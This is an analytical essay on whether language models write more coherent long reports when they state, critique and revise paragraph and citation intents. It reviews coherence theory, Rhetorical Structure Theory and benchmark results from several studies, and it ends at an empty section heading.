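# Using stated rhetorical intents to critique and revise a language model's own drafts

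## Rhetorical structure, coherence and the revision loop

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on everything before it. People now use these models to write long documents, such as reports, literature reviews and answers that draw on dozens of sources. The drafts are usually grammatical, but their paragraphs can repeat one another, come in the wrong order or have no clear purpose.

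One possible remedy is to have the model reread its draft and state the purpose, or intent, of each paragraph. An intent consists of a type, such as "definition" or "comparison", and a rationale, a sentence or two explaining the choice of type. The model then rewrites passages that do not fit their stated intent. In *Improving Attributed Long-Form Question Answering with Intent Awareness*, Zhao, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote better reports when they stated their intents while writing. One sentence of their discussion section suggests that intents might also support loops in which "models justify and revise their own structure", but they did not test this. It is therefore still unclear whether a model that labels its draft, justifies the labels and revises accordingly produces more coherent text, and when such revision helps or does harm.

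### Coherence and cohesion

Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together in meaning, order and purpose. Cohesion is narrower and covers only the visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated nouns and connecting words like "however". A cohesive text can still make no sense. Giora (1985), in *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence*, gives a passage that opens with the first man landing on the moon, moves to a fly that was "at the same time" in the narrator's aunt's soup, and adds that the soup, "however", did not even taste of chocolate. Every sentence connects to the one before, but the passage has no identifiable topic. The missing topic is the problem, not the connecting words. "At the same time" works if the second sentence instead reports that a boy in Alabama died of untreated pneumonia, because the reader can then find a topic, the unfair distribution of human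 resources.

A text can also be coherent without being cohesive. Giora quotes a newspaper passage that sets Kafka's Prague beside one artist's Tel Aviv and one poet's Jaffa, with no connectives or shared references between the sentences. The passage is coherent because each city illustrates the same idea, that people build their own worlds.

Another of Giora's examples is more relevant to revising a long document. In it, Ronit is never home because she lives near school; school is the center of the kids' social life; Uri has missed a lot of school, and tennis as well; Orit has given up chess. Each sentence connects well enough to the one before it, but the passage as a whole is incoherent. An editor who checked only that each paragraph follows from the last would miss this kind of problem. Giora's test is whether a reader can take every statement to be about one "discourse topic", though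 she concedes that she has no working rules for deriving that topic from a text.

Cohesion still helps readers identify the topic. "Mira lives near Rona. Rona has a moustache" reads oddly. Adding "by the way" to the second sentence doesn't change the facts, but it removes most of the oddness because the reader now knows that the moustache is a digression.

In *What is coherence?*, a message to a mailing list, the linguist Bill Mann (1999) classed coherence as a personal mental experience. He described it as a kind of impression that comes from reading, which people then treat as an attribute of the text. If he is right, any coherence score ultimately describes readers, or something standing in for them.

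### Relations, modes and moves

Mann helped develop Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which describes a text as a tree of discourse relations, the links of meaning between one stretch of text and another. RST grew out of work on computer programs that write. According to the RST site's *Introduction to RST*, a team at the University of Southern California was working on such programs around 1983 and found no theory of discourse detailed enough to guide the programming. The site's working definition of coherence is the absence of non-sequiturs and gaps, meaning that every part has a function readers can see and nothing seems to be missing. RST deals with the first of these conditions, the function of each part.

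To analyze a text, a trained reader cuts it into units, often single clauses, and joins neighboring units by relations. In most relations one span of text, the nucleus, is more essential to the writer's purpose than the other, the satellite. In an Evidence relation, for example, the claim is the nucleus and the supporting facts are the satellite. In a few relations, such as Contrast, the spans have equal weight. The reader then joins these larger spans in the same way until a single tree covers the whole text.

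The site analyzes a magazine abstract titled "Darwin as a Geologist". According to the abstract, people tend to view Darwin as a biologist, but his main work on the *Beagle* was geology. The analysis treats the statement about the *Beagle* as a satellite, offered as evidence for the title and opening remark. That one relation commits the analyst to four statements: the reader might not sufficiently believe that Darwin worked as a geologist, the reader will accept the fact about the *Beagle*, understanding this fact will increase the belief, and the author wanted it to. Analyzing the whole abstract produces about sixteen such statements. The word "evidence" is not in the abstract, but readers still infer the link. A version that denied the link would be incoherent, though it would not contradict itself.

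So an RST tree is already a set of claims about intentions. Moser and Moore argue in *Toward a Synthesis of Two Accounts of Discourse Structure* that the pairing of nucleus and satellite corresponds to dominance among a speaker's intentions in a rival theory built on intentions. The claims are still a reader's judgments, and according to the RST site, one text may have more than one valid analysis. *Rhetorical Structure Theory and coherence break identification*, a study of writing by learners of English, discusses some breaks in coherence that RST analysis locates and others that it does not.

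Discourse modes are a coarser description, classifying a passage by the kind of work it does, regardless of the surrounding text. Nineteenth-century rhetoric recognized four modes (narration, description, exposition and argument), and later lists vary. *Discourse Mode Identification in Essays* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2017) added the expression of emotion, following Chinese teaching practice, and illustrated all five with a trip along California's State Route 1. "We drove to San Francisco last year" would be narration. Stating that the road is a major north-south highway would be exposition, portraying the rugged cliffs would be description, calling a certain lighthouse a must-see would be argument, and declaring love for the ocean would be the expression of emotion.

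Song and colleagues had two high school teachers label sentences in student essays by mode, such as argument or emotion. About 22% of sentences had more than one mode. The teachers agreed poorly on argument at first, mainly because they confused it with emotion. For example, they disagreed about a sentence that compared a father's love to a fire lighting the lamp of hope. Agreement improved a good deal after they discussed the cases and rewrote the instructions. Zhao and colleagues based their list of paragraph intents on these modes, and like the modes, the intents don't record how one passage relates to another. The type "definition" doesn't show that the term first appeared two pages earlier, though the rationale might mention it. Zhao and colleagues leave to future work a tree or graph of intents that would show how one paragraph supports or contrasts with another.

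The third description is specific to a genre. John Swales, a linguist, found that introductions to research articles tend to make three "moves", each made up of smaller steps. They establish a territory (why the subject matters and what others have found), open a niche in it (what is missing), and occupy the niche (the present study). In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) compared the introductions of 76 applied linguistics papers with versions that four language models wrote from the same papers' content and references.

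The models mostly covered the full scheme, but the human authors followed it less closely. In 28% of cases the humans left out an entire move, and two thirds of their introductions returned to an earlier move, often to review more literature. Where a human author had omitted the niche, an explicit gap or the claim that the subject is important, the models supplied the missing element 86 to 96% of the time. A competent writer may have good reason to skip a function, so a method that checks drafts against a list of functions should treat a missing one as, at most, a reason to look at the draft again.

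### How people plan and revise

Writing teachers have long used a method close to the proposed loop, the reverse outline, in which the writer notes what each paragraph of a finished draft does. In University of Washington's *The Reverse Outline* (2025), writers put each paragraph's topic and purpose in the left margin and its contribution to the overall argument in the right. They then copy the thesis, the first and last sentences of each body paragraph and the conclusion into a new document, and compare this skeleton with their notes. The two margins separate what a paragraph does from whether the document needs that done, two questions that a single label tends to merge.

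Washington State University's *Reverse Outlines* explains that a reverse outline shows the structure a draft actually has, which may differ from the one the writer intended. This makes some faults easy to see. If two entries make similar points, Brandeis University advises combining the paragraphs or changing one of them. If an entry covers several topics, the paragraph probably needs dividing. This classroom advice is plausible, but it is not experimental evidence that the method works.

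Research on how people write supports the general idea that they alternate between drafting and revising. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes described writing as planning, translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing, with writers moving back and forth among the three. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to log the keystrokes of ten computer science graduate students over four months as they worked on five papers. Annotators then assigned each of 61,504 writing actions one of fifteen intentions. Planning accounted for about 10% of actions, drafting and inserting material for 65%, and revision for 25%. Most revision aimed at clarity or appearance. Moving text to improve its flow made up 3.7% of all actions, and repairing logical links between sentences or paragraphs made up 3.3%.

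The writers moved between intentions rather than working in neat stages, and pursued three or more in 57% of sessions. Revision took about 30% of writing time in the first third of a project and 47% in the last, but it often led back to new text. *ScholaWrite* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, found that new text followed an edit for clarity 35% of the time. The sample is small and comes from one field. The extension also missed any planning done on paper or in another program, so the true share of planning is probably higher.

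Le and colleagues also tried an automated process somewhat like the loop. They gave a small Llama model the abstract of a published paper and had it predict the next writing intention and edit the text to match, a hundred times over. A copy they had trained on the keystroke records switched among planning, drafting and revising much as people do, but all three human judges favored the untrained copy on fluency and coherence. On average, only 16 of the trained copy's hundred edits fitted the intention it had just predicted, against 38 for the untrained copy. Models of this size are weak by current standards, so I would not read much into the absolute numbers, but a model can evidently learn to switch between writing activities as people do without writing better.

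### The loop in symbols

Some notation will help keep the steps apart. Let x be the user's request together with any source material, and let y₀ be the first draft, made up of paragraphs p₁ to pₙ. One round of the loop then has four steps:

1. Label: L(y₀) = ((t₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, rₙ)), where tᵢ is the type of paragraph i and rᵢ the rationale for it.
2. Criticize: f = C(x, y₀, L(y₀)), a written statement of what is wrong.
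3. Revise: y₁ = R(x, y₀, f).
4. Decide: keep y₁ if J(x, y₁) > J(x, y₀), where J is some judgment of quality. Otherwise keep y₀ and stop.

If y₁ survives, it replaces y₀ and the model labels it again, since a rewritten paragraph may no longer serve the same purpose. The loop also stops when the critique finds nothing to fix, or after a set number of rounds. Without the first step, this is ordinary self-refinement, as in the 2023 method Self-Refine. When one model performs every step without tools, reference answers or other outside help, the process is called intrinsic self-correction, and J is the model's evaluation of its own work.

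Suppose a report on tides has a paragraph labeled "definition", with the rationale that it tells the reader what a neap tide is. The paragraph actually recounts the history of the word and never says that a neap tide is one with an unusually small range. The model notices the mismatch when it critiques the draft and adds the missing sentence when it revises. The loop works as intended here, but only because the label was wrong about the text. An accurate labeler would have written "narration", which matches the paragraph. The model could then find the fault only by comparing the paragraph with the request, the needs of later paragraphs, or a record of what the paragraph was supposed to do. A human writer making a reverse outline usually remembers the plan, but a model given only the finished draft has to infer one.

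This is why it matters when the model states its intents. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, each paragraph's intent came before its text. Writing zᵢ for such an intent, and P for the probabilities from which the model draws its words, the order is:

- Intent before writing: the model draws zᵢ from P(z | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁), then pᵢ from P(p | x, p₁ … pᵢ₋₁, zᵢ).
- Label after writing: the model draws (tᵢ, rᵢ) from P(t, r | x, y₀).

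An intent stated before writing is part of what the model conditions on, so it can shape every word of the paragraph. A label added afterwards can affect the words only through the critique and the revision. Gains from stating intents in advance are therefore poor evidence for gains from labeling afterwards. There is a good case for combining the two. If the model saves each zᵢ, the critique can compare it with tᵢ, which gives the model something like the writer's memory of the plan.

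Structure supplied in advance has had mixed effects. *Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had a model build RST trees of the passages it had retrieved, map the relations among those passages, and write a plan before answering. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the full system scored 62.07 out of 100, as judged by a language model. Removing the plan lowered the score by 2.3 points and removing the trees lowered it by 5.9, so most of the benefit seems to have come from understanding the sources.

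When Sadallah and colleagues gave their four models Swales's definitions and told them to plan the moves before writing, every model's introductions became more uniform, even though the instructions said that moves could recur and come in any order. Claude's 76 introductions went from 24 distinct sequences of moves to 11, while the human authors had used 36. In a blind test, a reader trained to look for these patterns identified all 30 guided Claude introductions as machine-written, compared with 24 of 30 unguided ones. The study measured distance from human practice, and uniform introductions may serve some readers well. But knowing the categories doesn't necessarily make a writer's introductions uniform. Several of the 76 papers were about Swales's scheme or similar moves, and the four of these that an expert examined followed no common structure.

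## Stating intents while writing: the method and its measured gains

Language models learn to write from finished documents, which rarely include the author's reasons for putting a paragraph or a citation where it is. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this gap holds models back, and tested whether a model writes better reports when it has to state such reasons in tags as it goes. In *IGA* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), an earlier writing assistant, the user placed similar tags to mark where a text needed, say, a description or a contrast, and the model filled it in. Zhao and colleagues have the model choose the tags as well.

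### The tags and the prompt

The task is to answer a scientific question with a report of several sections, citing sources throughout. The model states an intent for every paragraph and every citation, choosing from these types:

| Applies to | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | Exposition | Explain something or give background |
| Paragraph | Definition | Fix the meaning and limits of a term or theory |
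| Paragraph | Argumentation | Support a claim with evidence or reasoning |
| Paragraph | Compare-contrast | Set out similarities or differences |
| Paragraph | Cause-effect | Explain why something happened or what followed |
| Paragraph | Problem-solution | State a problem and a response to it |
| Paragraph | Evaluation | Judge strengths, weaknesses or significance |
| Paragraph | Narration | Recount events or steps in order |
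| Citation | Background | Give relevant information about the field |
| Citation | Motivation | Show a need for certain data, goals or methods |
| Citation | Uses | Draw on the source's data or methods |
| Citation | Extension | Build on the source's data or methods |
| Citation | Comparison or contrast | Relate the sentence to the source by likeness or difference |
| Citation | Future | Point to the source as a direction for later work |

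The paragraph types extend the discourse modes but exclude the expression of emotion. The citation types come from ACL-ARC, a collection of computational linguistics papers in which annotators recorded the reason for each citation.

Each tag appears in the text of the report and consists of an opening marker, the type in square brackets, the rationale and a closing marker. A paragraph's tag comes before the paragraph. In a report on tides, the model might write "Definition" as the type, explain in the rationale that readers need to know what a neap tide is before the report compares tidal ranges, and then write the paragraph.

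The model writes a citation's tag after the sentence and before the citation number. The claim is already written by then, so the rationale can influence only which source the model cites and what it writes next. A citation intent is therefore more like a check after writing, except that the model cannot go back and change the sentence.

Zhao and colleagues told the model to write a separate rationale for each source it cites, summarizing the relevant part of the passage and connecting it to the sentence. The model therefore has to return to the evidence each time it cites a source, which might improve its citations even if the type labels had no effect. Most of the prompt is ordinary advice on report writing, such as grouping related passages, acknowledging conflicting findings and using simple words. The prompt also allows the model to add facts from memory when the passages are insufficient,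 as long as it marks them.

The researchers used the same sources for each question with and without intents, so that differences in search would not affect the results. They collected these sources in advance by searching Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and having a language model extract the useful parts.

### Results for three large models

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on three benchmarks, each scored by a model judge.

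The main benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, has 100 test questions. Its overall score averages four measures: whether the report contains the key points in a rubric, whether each paragraph is on topic, whether cited passages support the claims attached to them (citation precision), and whether claims that need support have it (citation recall).

For DeepScholar Bench, the models wrote related-work sections for 63 recent papers. The overall score averages coverage of essential facts, organization, citation precision, and the share of claims that the cited sources fully support. ResearchQA scores answers against rubrics derived from survey articles, and the researchers used its 50 questions on artificial intelligence. The benchmark's creators had obtained better results without retrieval, so the models received no sources and stated only paragraph intents.

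Overall scores without and with intents were:

| Model | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepScholar Bench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.1 → 86.0 | 46.8 → 43.2 | 76.3 → 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 → 89.7 | 54.8 → 57.8 | 71.9 → 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85.4 → 89.0 | 58.1 → 59.9 | 74.3 → 75.7 |

Eight of the nine scores rose, by 0.9 to 3.6 points, and the average change across all nine was about 1.5 points. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 2.9 for large models in their abstract, presumably because they selected or weighted the metrics differently.

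Paired t-tests on the overall scores gave a p-value of 0.013 for Gemini and 0.072 for o3. Zhao and colleagues count both as significant at a threshold of 0.1, but only Gemini's is below the more usual 0.05. They report no test for Claude, whose gain on the main benchmark was the largest, or for any individual measure.

The individual measures show where the gains were:

| Measure | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
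|---|---|---|---|
| **ScholarQA-CS2** | | | |
| Key points | 91.4 → 90.7 | 82.6 → 82.6 | 84.3 → 85.5 |
| Paragraphs on topic | 96.5 → 96.6 | 94.1 → 94.5 | 87.9 → 89.3 |
| Citation precision | 89.4 → 89.9 | 93.2 → 95.7 | 89.6 → 95.1 |
| Citation recall | 63.4 → 66.9 | 82.4 → 86.1 | 79.6 → 86.0 |
| **DeepScholar Bench** | | | |
| Essential facts | 47.0 → 49.1 | 49.0 → 49.0 | 54.0 → 53.3 |
| Organization | 61.1 → 64.1 | 63.1 → 58.0 | 64.1 → 65.3 |
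| Citation precision | 39.1 → 27.2 | 53.0 → 61.1 | 56.6 → 60.1 |
| Supported claims | 40.2 → 34.3 | 54.2 → 63.3 | 57.6 → 61.1 |

On ScholarQA-CS2, nearly all of the improvement was in citations. With intents, Gemini also used a larger share of the passages available to it, without losing precision. Zhao and colleagues think the other scores barely moved because strong models already find the key facts and stay on topic. Better citations can't explain the ResearchQA gains, because that benchmark checks content and the models had no sources to cite. Paragraph intents may also help a model avoid leaving out content it should cover, though the test had only 50 questions in one field.

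On DeepScholar Bench, o3 covered more of the essential facts and organized its sections better, but its citations became much worse. It was already the least reliable of the three at citing. When Zhao and colleagues examined 20 claims from its answers, nearly 60% contained details about a paper that were missing from the passages it was given and seemed to come from o3's memory.

When o3 stated only paragraph intents, it scored 49.3 overall, better than with no intents, and its citation precision returned to 39.1. The citation intents therefore seem to have caused the damage. Having to explain each citation did not stop o3 from attaching sources to claims they didn't support, and may have made it do so more often. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues list results only for Gemini and Claude and describe the improvement as consistent.

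### Which part of the method helps

Zhao and colleagues also tested each kind of intent separately with Gemini. Gemini's overall score on ScholarQA-CS2 was 88.1 with no intents, 88.6 with citation intents, 89.1 with paragraph intents and 89.7 with both. Paragraph intents alone raised citation precision to 95.2 and recall to 85.6, almost as much as citation intents did, so the citation gains can't come only from rereading the source before citing it. Perhaps a paragraph with a definite purpose contains fewer loose claims, but nobody has tested this.

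Differences this small are hard to interpret. Gemini's paragraphs scored 1.2 to 2.4 points lower for staying on topic with either kind of intent alone, but slightly higher with both. Noise is the only obvious explanation for that pattern.

The researchers then compared intents with two general prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model reason step by step before it answers, and ReAct has it alternate between reasoning and actions such as searching. Gemini scored 81.3 with chain-of-thought and 77.6 with ReAct, compared with 89.7 with intents and 88.1 with no special method. Its reports lost key points as well as citation quality. The comparison therefore mostly shows that these two methods suit the task badly. ReAct presumably could add little because the sources were already fixed.

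Planning in advance was a stronger competitor. The model first wrote a likely citation intent and a relevance score for each retrieved paper, then wrote the report from the reordered list. Planning scored 86.5 for o3, 88.4 for Gemini and 89.4 for Claude. For o3 and Claude, this was at least as good as tagging the text with intents in the main results. In the planning comparison, however, tagging scored 86.2, 90.7 and 90.0, up to a point higher than in the main results. If those scores come from a second run of the same method, chance variation is about as large as o3's whole gain.

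The exact list of types seems to matter less than stating some purpose. Gemini scored 89.3 when it invented its own types, close to its 89.7 with the fixed lists. It did best, at 91.6, when the prompt named only the three most common types of each kind and let it add others. But a model that invents its own types may use "Example", "Exemplify" and "Instance" for the same thing, which would make labels harder to compare across a whole draft in a revision loop.

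### Organization and coherence

Only one of these measures, organization on DeepScholar Bench, relates directly to coherence. It rose by 3.0 points for o3 and 1.2 for Claude, and fell by 5.1 for Gemini. The average across the three models hardly changed, from 62.8 to 62.5. With 63 reports per condition and no significance test, any of these changes could be due to chance.

The models also had limited room to improve or worsen the structure. Zhao and colleagues considered the original task underspecified, so they supplied the subheadings of the human-written section along with the paper's title, and these subheadings already set the main topics.

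The study is therefore decent evidence that stating intents improves citations in some models, but very weak evidence about coherence. Shuffling a report's paragraphs would barely change its citation precision, citation recall or coverage of key points, so a report can get a high overall score on ScholarQA-CS2 and still be hard to follow.

o3's best organization score, 66.0, came with paragraph intents alone, so the citation tags may hurt organization. Gemini's organization score fell while its share of supported claims rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because the extra evidence made its sections harder to arrange. Both explanations are guesses, since the researchers did not run Gemini or Claude with paragraph intents alone on this benchmark.

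Stating intents may also have little effect on the document as a whole, because an intent doesn't record how its paragraph relates to the others. Zhao and colleagues hope that a tree or graph of intents would help models write more than "well-formed but somewhat isolated paragraphs".

### Training smaller models on intents

Small models gained almost nothing from the prompt alone. Asking for intents moved Qwen3-8B from 80.7 to 80.9 on ScholarQA-CS2, and lowered the scores of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reports with intents for 1,000 research questions, and trained the small models, the students, on three versions of this material:

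- **Explicit:** the reports keep all their tags and rationales.
- **Implicit:** the researchers delete the tags and rationales, leaving an ordinary report.
- **Multiview:** each report appears in four forms, with both kinds of intent, paragraph intents only, citation intents only, and none. The prompt changes to match.

They kept the amount of training the same, so the multiview students did not get four times as much. For comparison, they trained other students on reports that Gemini wrote for the same questions without stating intents.

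In the following ScholarQA-CS2 scores, the first number is for the ordinary prompt and the second for the prompt requesting intents:

| Student | Untrained | Plain reports | Explicit | Implicit | Multiview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.7 / 80.9 | 83.2 / 84.6 | 86.7 / 88.0 | 86.7 / 87.1 | 87.9 / 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4 / 64.7 | 84.4 / 85.5 | 87.8 / 85.8 | 87.2 / 87.8 | 87.5 / 89.2 |
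| Qwen3-4B | 80.9 / 80.2 | 83.4 / 86.7 | 86.3 / 87.5 | 83.7 / 85.2 | 87.9 / 87.0 |

The abstract's average gain of 12.3 points for small models is the gain of multiview students over untrained ones. Much of it comes simply from fine-tuning on Gemini's reports, especially for Llama, which gained 18 points from plain reports alone. Multiview students score 4.6 points higher on average than students trained on plain reports. That is still more than the large models gained from the prompt, and again most of the improvement is in citations.

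Under the ordinary prompt, the implicit students had no tags in their training data or their writing, but they still scored higher than the students trained on plain reports, by 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.8 for Llama and only 0.3 for Qwen3-4B. The intents must have changed Gemini's reports in ways that the students could learn from the prose alone.

Explicit training, which keeps the tags, worked better than implicit training for some student models but not others. Qwen3-4B did better with explicit training whether or not the prompt asked for intents. Llama did better with implicit training when the prompt asked for intents, but slightly better with explicit training when it didn't. On DeepScholar Bench, the implicit version of Qwen3-8B scored highest at 60.3, ahead of Claude with intents (59.9), the explicit version (59.5) and the multiview version (57.5).

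So a developer can use intents to produce better examples and then discard them. A student model's good score is also no evidence that the model plans by intents, since some of the best students never learned to state any.

The same DeepScholar results show the study's largest improvement in organization. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 59.0, the explicit and implicit versions both scored 68.0, and the multiview version scored 60.0. This would be the best evidence in the study for an effect on coherence, but there is no student trained on plain reports to compare with, so the whole improvement could come from imitating how Gemini organizes reports.

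### Label frequencies and the reader study

Zhao and colleagues counted how often the large models used each type of intent, and compared the citation intents with the human annotations in ACL-ARC. "Comparison or contrast" accounted for 4 to 5% of the models' citations, compared with 17.5% of the human ones. "Background" accounted for 21 to 30%, compared with 51.9%, and "uses" for 40 to 56%, compared with 18.5%. They conclude that models tend to inform and describe where people would compare.

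They may be right, but the comparison is imperfect because annotators labeled citations in other people's research papers, whereas the models labeled citations in their own answers to questions. Research papers often use another group's data or method, but reports that summarize the literature seldom do, so the models were probably applying "uses" loosely, to mean that a sentence draws on the source.

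The paragraph types have no human reference to compare against. Exposition made up 40% of Claude's paragraphs and 51.5% of Gemini's. A label that fits half the paragraphs doesn't help much in finding the ones that are out of place, so a revision loop using these types would depend heavily on the rationales.

Zhao and colleagues end a discussion of such counts by suggesting a revision loop, but they don't describe how the critique would work. In the same discussion, they propose using intents to diagnose how models write and to design scoring rubrics that reward balanced comparisons or chains of cause and effect.

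The researchers also recruited 20 people with a master's degree or PhD in computer science to read reports on questions they chose themselves. One group used an interface that showed section titles and the first sentence of each paragraph, folded away the rest, and displayed source passages when the reader pointed at a citation. The other group saw all this plus the intents. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the displayed information helped them decide, without opening the paragraph, whether to read on, and that they felt confident about what they would learn by following the citation.

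The average rating for paragraphs was 4.47 with intents and 3.84 without, and for citations it was 4.46 with intents and 3.62 without. The difference appeared both among participants the researchers recruited personally and among those from Prolific, a paid recruitment service. One participant wrote that the citation types "let me quickly judge whether the citation was central to the argument".

These readers rated the intents as signposts and did not score the organization, clarity or coherence of the prose. The slides nevertheless present the ratings as "readability" gains of 16% and 23.2%, which come from the ratios of the averages above. The study does suggest that intents could be useful even without improving the writing, since readers of a long report may like to see what each paragraph is for before opening it.

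### Two related methods

In *SWI* (Yin, Hwang and Carenini, 2025), the model states an intent before every sentence, without choosing from fixed types. The researchers instructed Llama-3-8B, a small model, to write a short statement of purpose inside tags and then the sentence it explains. When asked to summarize a news story about a dog that balances a tennis ball, the model wrote that it would describe the trick, then described it. Next it wrote that it would mention the dog's other interests, mentioned them, and finished with a one-sentence summary.

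Across six sets of news articles, dialogues and how-to guides, stating intents while writing raised the average overlap with human-written summaries from 17.11 to 19.03 on ROUGE, a 100-point measure that counts shared words and phrases. Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini break 100 summaries from each set into individual facts and compare these with the facts in the human versions. On average, the share of the model's facts that matched the human ones rose from about 22% to 30%, while the share of the human facts that the model included fell from about 64% to 52%. A score combining the two shares improved on all six sets. Much of the effect may come from the model writing shorter summaries, which contain fewer stray facts but also fewer of the right ones.

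The method also raised average accuracy across several mathematics problem sets from 51.74% to 55.08%. Chain-of-thought prompting reached 52.98%. A prompt telling the model to analyze the intent of the question, find relevant information and reason step by step did slightly better than the method, at 55.50%. On multiple-choice questions, average accuracy rose from 51.57% to 61.65%, but the baseline was unusually weak because the ordinary prompt did worse than random guessing on two of the eight sets.

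Yin and colleagues had people rate how well the text followed the stated intents, on a scale from 1 to 3. The averages were 2.70 and 2.83 for two sets of news summaries. They call this measure coherence, but it measures the fit between an intent and the sentence after it, and does not measure whether the sentences form a good summary. If even a small model usually follows its stated intents, as these ratings suggest, the revision loop will find few faults by comparing text with intent, and the draft may still have a poor plan.

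Disco-RAG differs in that it labels the sources before the model writes. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on long-document reasoning by 12.7 points over ordinary retrieval. The benefit grew with the amount of source material, from 8 points for the shortest inputs to 19 for the longest. A generic plan with no analysis of rhetorical structure added only 1.3 to 2.1 points to ordinary retrieval.

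Liu and colleagues also asked three graduate students to rate summaries of 15 scientific articles from 1 to 3. Faithfulness to the article rose from 1.67 with ordinary retrieval to 2.53 with Disco-RAG, and relevance from 1.87 to 2.40. The students did not rate coherence, so here too the human ratings don't show whether it improved.

In their most relevant experiment here, Liu and colleagues damaged the structures on purpose. Shuffling some of the relation labels in the trees lowered the long-document score to 55.48, below the 56.22 that the system reached without trees. Damage also left the score lower than removal did for the map of relations among passages (55.50 with some labels replaced, 57.10 without the map) and for the plan (57.50 with some steps out of order, 59.75 without a plan). The gaps are small and each setting was run once, but the consistent pattern suggests that a model that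 relies on a wrong label may do worse than one with no label.

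## Labelling the paragraphs of a draft

The Disco-RAG experiments with damaged structures suggest that a wrong label can be worse than no label, so the revision loop depends on how accurately a model can name what a passage does. No published test seems to measure this accuracy for the paragraph intents of Zhao and colleagues, or for text that the model wrote itself. In tests of similar tasks, models come close to trained people at naming the functions of passages in research papers but do badly at naming the discourse relations between clauses.

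### Dividing the text and choosing labels

Many paragraphs in a draft do two things, which makes it hard to give each one a single type. A paragraph in a report on tides might define a neap tide and then compare its range with that of a spring tide. The labeler can pick the main function, list both, or split the paragraph and label the parts. If it picks only the definition, the label omits the comparison. Listing both keeps the information, but if the labeler can always add another type, almost any paragraph will fit its labels. Splitting is the most informative option and also shows where a writer might divide the paragraph, but the labeler has to find the right place to split.

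Sadallah and colleagues took the third option, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to label hundreds of introductions with Swales's moves and steps. When they asked it only for boundaries, it found too few segments, an average of 6.6 per introduction where experts had marked 9.6. When it labeled each sentence separately and they merged neighbors with the same label, it found too many, 10.5 against 9.2, because it had trouble keeping one label across several sentences. Dividing and labeling in a single step worked best. In a pilot, this raised the F1 score for boundaries from 0.50 to 0.71. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed answers and wrong ones. A model apparently finds a passage's boundaries more easily when it also labels the passage's purpose.

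The researchers then tested GPT-5.5 on 32 introductions that experts had already labeled. For comparison, two graduate students each labeled 16 of them, using the same manual as the model:

| Agreement with the experts | GPT-5.5 | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Move (3 labels), accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Step (10 labels), accuracy | 69.4% | 75.2% |
| Boundaries, F1 | 0.725 | 0.756 |

This is the most encouraging result for the loop, because moves and steps resemble paragraph intents more than anything else researchers have tested. But the test was small and covered only one field, and no introduction went to both students, so it can't show how often they would have agreed.

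The table also shows that both the model and the students matched the experts far more often on three moves than on ten steps. But coarser labels reveal fewer faults. For example, a paragraph that was supposed to review the literature but only says why the subject matters would still be labelled with the right move, "establishing a territory". The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because about 60% of the segments in the human introductions establish a territory, so a labeler that always gave this answer would be right more than half the time.

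Results for spoken stories are similar. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the best model, R1, had an agreement of 0.794 with human annotators on the large-scale structure of a story, compared with 0.872 between humans. Smaller models that researchers could run on their own computers did much worse, as smaller models also did when Zhao and colleagues prompted them for intents.

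### Tests on relations between clauses

The largest body of evidence concerns discourse relations. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) showed models two stretches of text in context and asked which of 17 labels, such as contrast, condition and elaboration, described the relation between them. The examples came from 38 collections in 16 languages, which follow six schemes of analysis. Of the models tested this way, GPT-5-mini did best overall, with an accuracy of 36% to 57% depending on the scheme. The best system trained on labeled examples scored between 65% and 83%, although it had fewer than 4 billion parameters.

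In *CLaC at DISRPT 2025*, Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim (2025) had Claude Opus 4, a model that Zhao and colleagues had also asked to state its intents, choose among the same 17 labels. It chose the right relation 40.9% of the time, while the trained system built by Turk and colleagues scored 67.5%. Answering "elaboration" every time would have scored about 23%.

Newer and larger models have not closed the gap. In *Worth Their Weights?*, Gessler and Zeldes (2026) tested discourse parsing, in which a program builds the whole RST tree for a text. On *Wall Street Journal* articles, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 28.2 out of 100 when prompted with a few worked examples. A trained parser built on a model of 150 million parameters scored 48.6. The best parser, a version of Google's Gemma 4 that the researchers trained for the task, scored 55.1.

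DeepSeek did poorly partly because it broke the required notation for 9 of the 38 articles, each of which counted as zero. But Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, scored only 24.0 even though the researchers' software forced it to follow the notation. Large models can learn the task, as Gemma 4 did, but prompting alone is not enough.

Some disagreement with the experts is unavoidable, because people disagree too. Li and Carenini collected figures for human agreement, mostly as kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement is between about 0.55 and 0.95 for most collections, though it is 0.31 for one. Where people often disagree, a model's "error" may be another reasonable reading. But human disagreement can't be the main explanation for the low scores. In GUM, a collection of English texts of many kinds, annotators reached a kappa of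 0.9, yet GPT-5-mini scored only 36% on the scheme GUM uses. The comparison is rough, because the annotators used the original labels and the model used a merged list.

### Teaching the model the labels

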